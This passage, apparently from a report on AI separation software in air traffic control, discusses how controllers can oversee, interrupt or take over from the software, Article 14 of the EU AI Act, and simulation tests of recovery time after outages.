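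2. It decides whether to consult the controller, when to do so and how to put the question. It works back from the last moment at which an answer would be useful and leaves a fixed minimum time for thought. Within the period that remains, it looks for a moment when the controller is not busy, using signs such as eye movements.
3. The controller reads the question and answers it. The question is whether the aircraft may fly closer to the boundary, and it mentions that there is no conflicting traffic on the other side. If the software asked only whether to turn left or right, the controller would have to study the conflict first.
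4. The software carries out the right turn if the controller agrees, and the left turn otherwise.

If the controller is too busy or doesn't reply, the software also chooses the left turn. The flight is a little longer but just as safe. This makes the design useful for routine decisions, as Nylin and colleagues intend. They leave critical situations to alarms and backup systems.

Prompting the controller with questions can't help when the software misses a conflict or during an outage, because no question would appear in either case. This approach might even make an outage harder to handle, because the controller would work mainly on goals and plans, with no need to follow the details or monitor the software, and would have to return to those details with little recent practice. Choosing a good moment for a question also depends on measuring workload reliably, which was difficult in the experiments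 on vigilance and fatigue. Nylin and colleagues illustrated the idea with a scripted simulation but did not report a test with controllers.

### What the law requires

Legal and certification barriers still kept AI from making tactical control decisions in service in 2024, according to de Rooij, Tisza and Borst. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and under Article 14 they must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. In aviation the Act works indirectly, by requiring the EU to take such requirements into account when it writes aviation safety rules. Those rules and EASA therefore determine the detailed requirements for developers of separation software. Article 14 sets no maximum takeover time and no test that controllers must pass.

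The power to stop a system is also of limited use here, because stopping separation software creates an outage.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes what effective oversight requires. In a handover, the person needs enough situation awareness to take control safely. To catch errors, the person needs errors that are detectable, the ability to spot them, and an intervention that works. The paper warns that a badly designed arrangement can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The six-controller experiment came close to this, because the controllers could take back any flight but remained responsible for many flights they were barely following.

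### What the controller would still have to do

| Design | If the software stops | If the software misses a conflict | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht delegation | Take back flights that have had little attention | Find it among those flights | 6 and 14 controllers, with working software |
| Mallard | Take over the sector, ideally with up to 15 minutes before anything is urgent | Find it unaided | Expert reviews and a few simple scenarios |
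| Hawk and Falcon | Take over the sector, perhaps with an instruction already due | Find it unaided | Instructors graded working agents |
| Autonomy Degradation Workspace | Return to detailed work that the software had been doing | Find it unaided | A scripted example |

None of the designs makes a missed conflict much easier to catch. Delegation may preserve the skill a controller needs in an outage, but it gives the controller no extra time. Mallard could provide that time, though it doesn't help preserve skill. A centre could combine them by letting the software handle only flights that would stay separated without further instructions. The controller would then have practice on the difficult flights and some time to get to know the others. Unlike TSAFE, this protection wouldn't depend on a second program working after the first had failed.

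Researchers could test much of this in simulation. They could stop an agent at random moments in the exam exercises, let the simulated aircraft fly on without instructions and record how long separation lasts. This would measure the time available for recovery and would not require controllers. To measure how long a person needs to recover, researchers would have to repeat the outage with a controller at the screen who had been watching or sharing the traffic for a realistic period.
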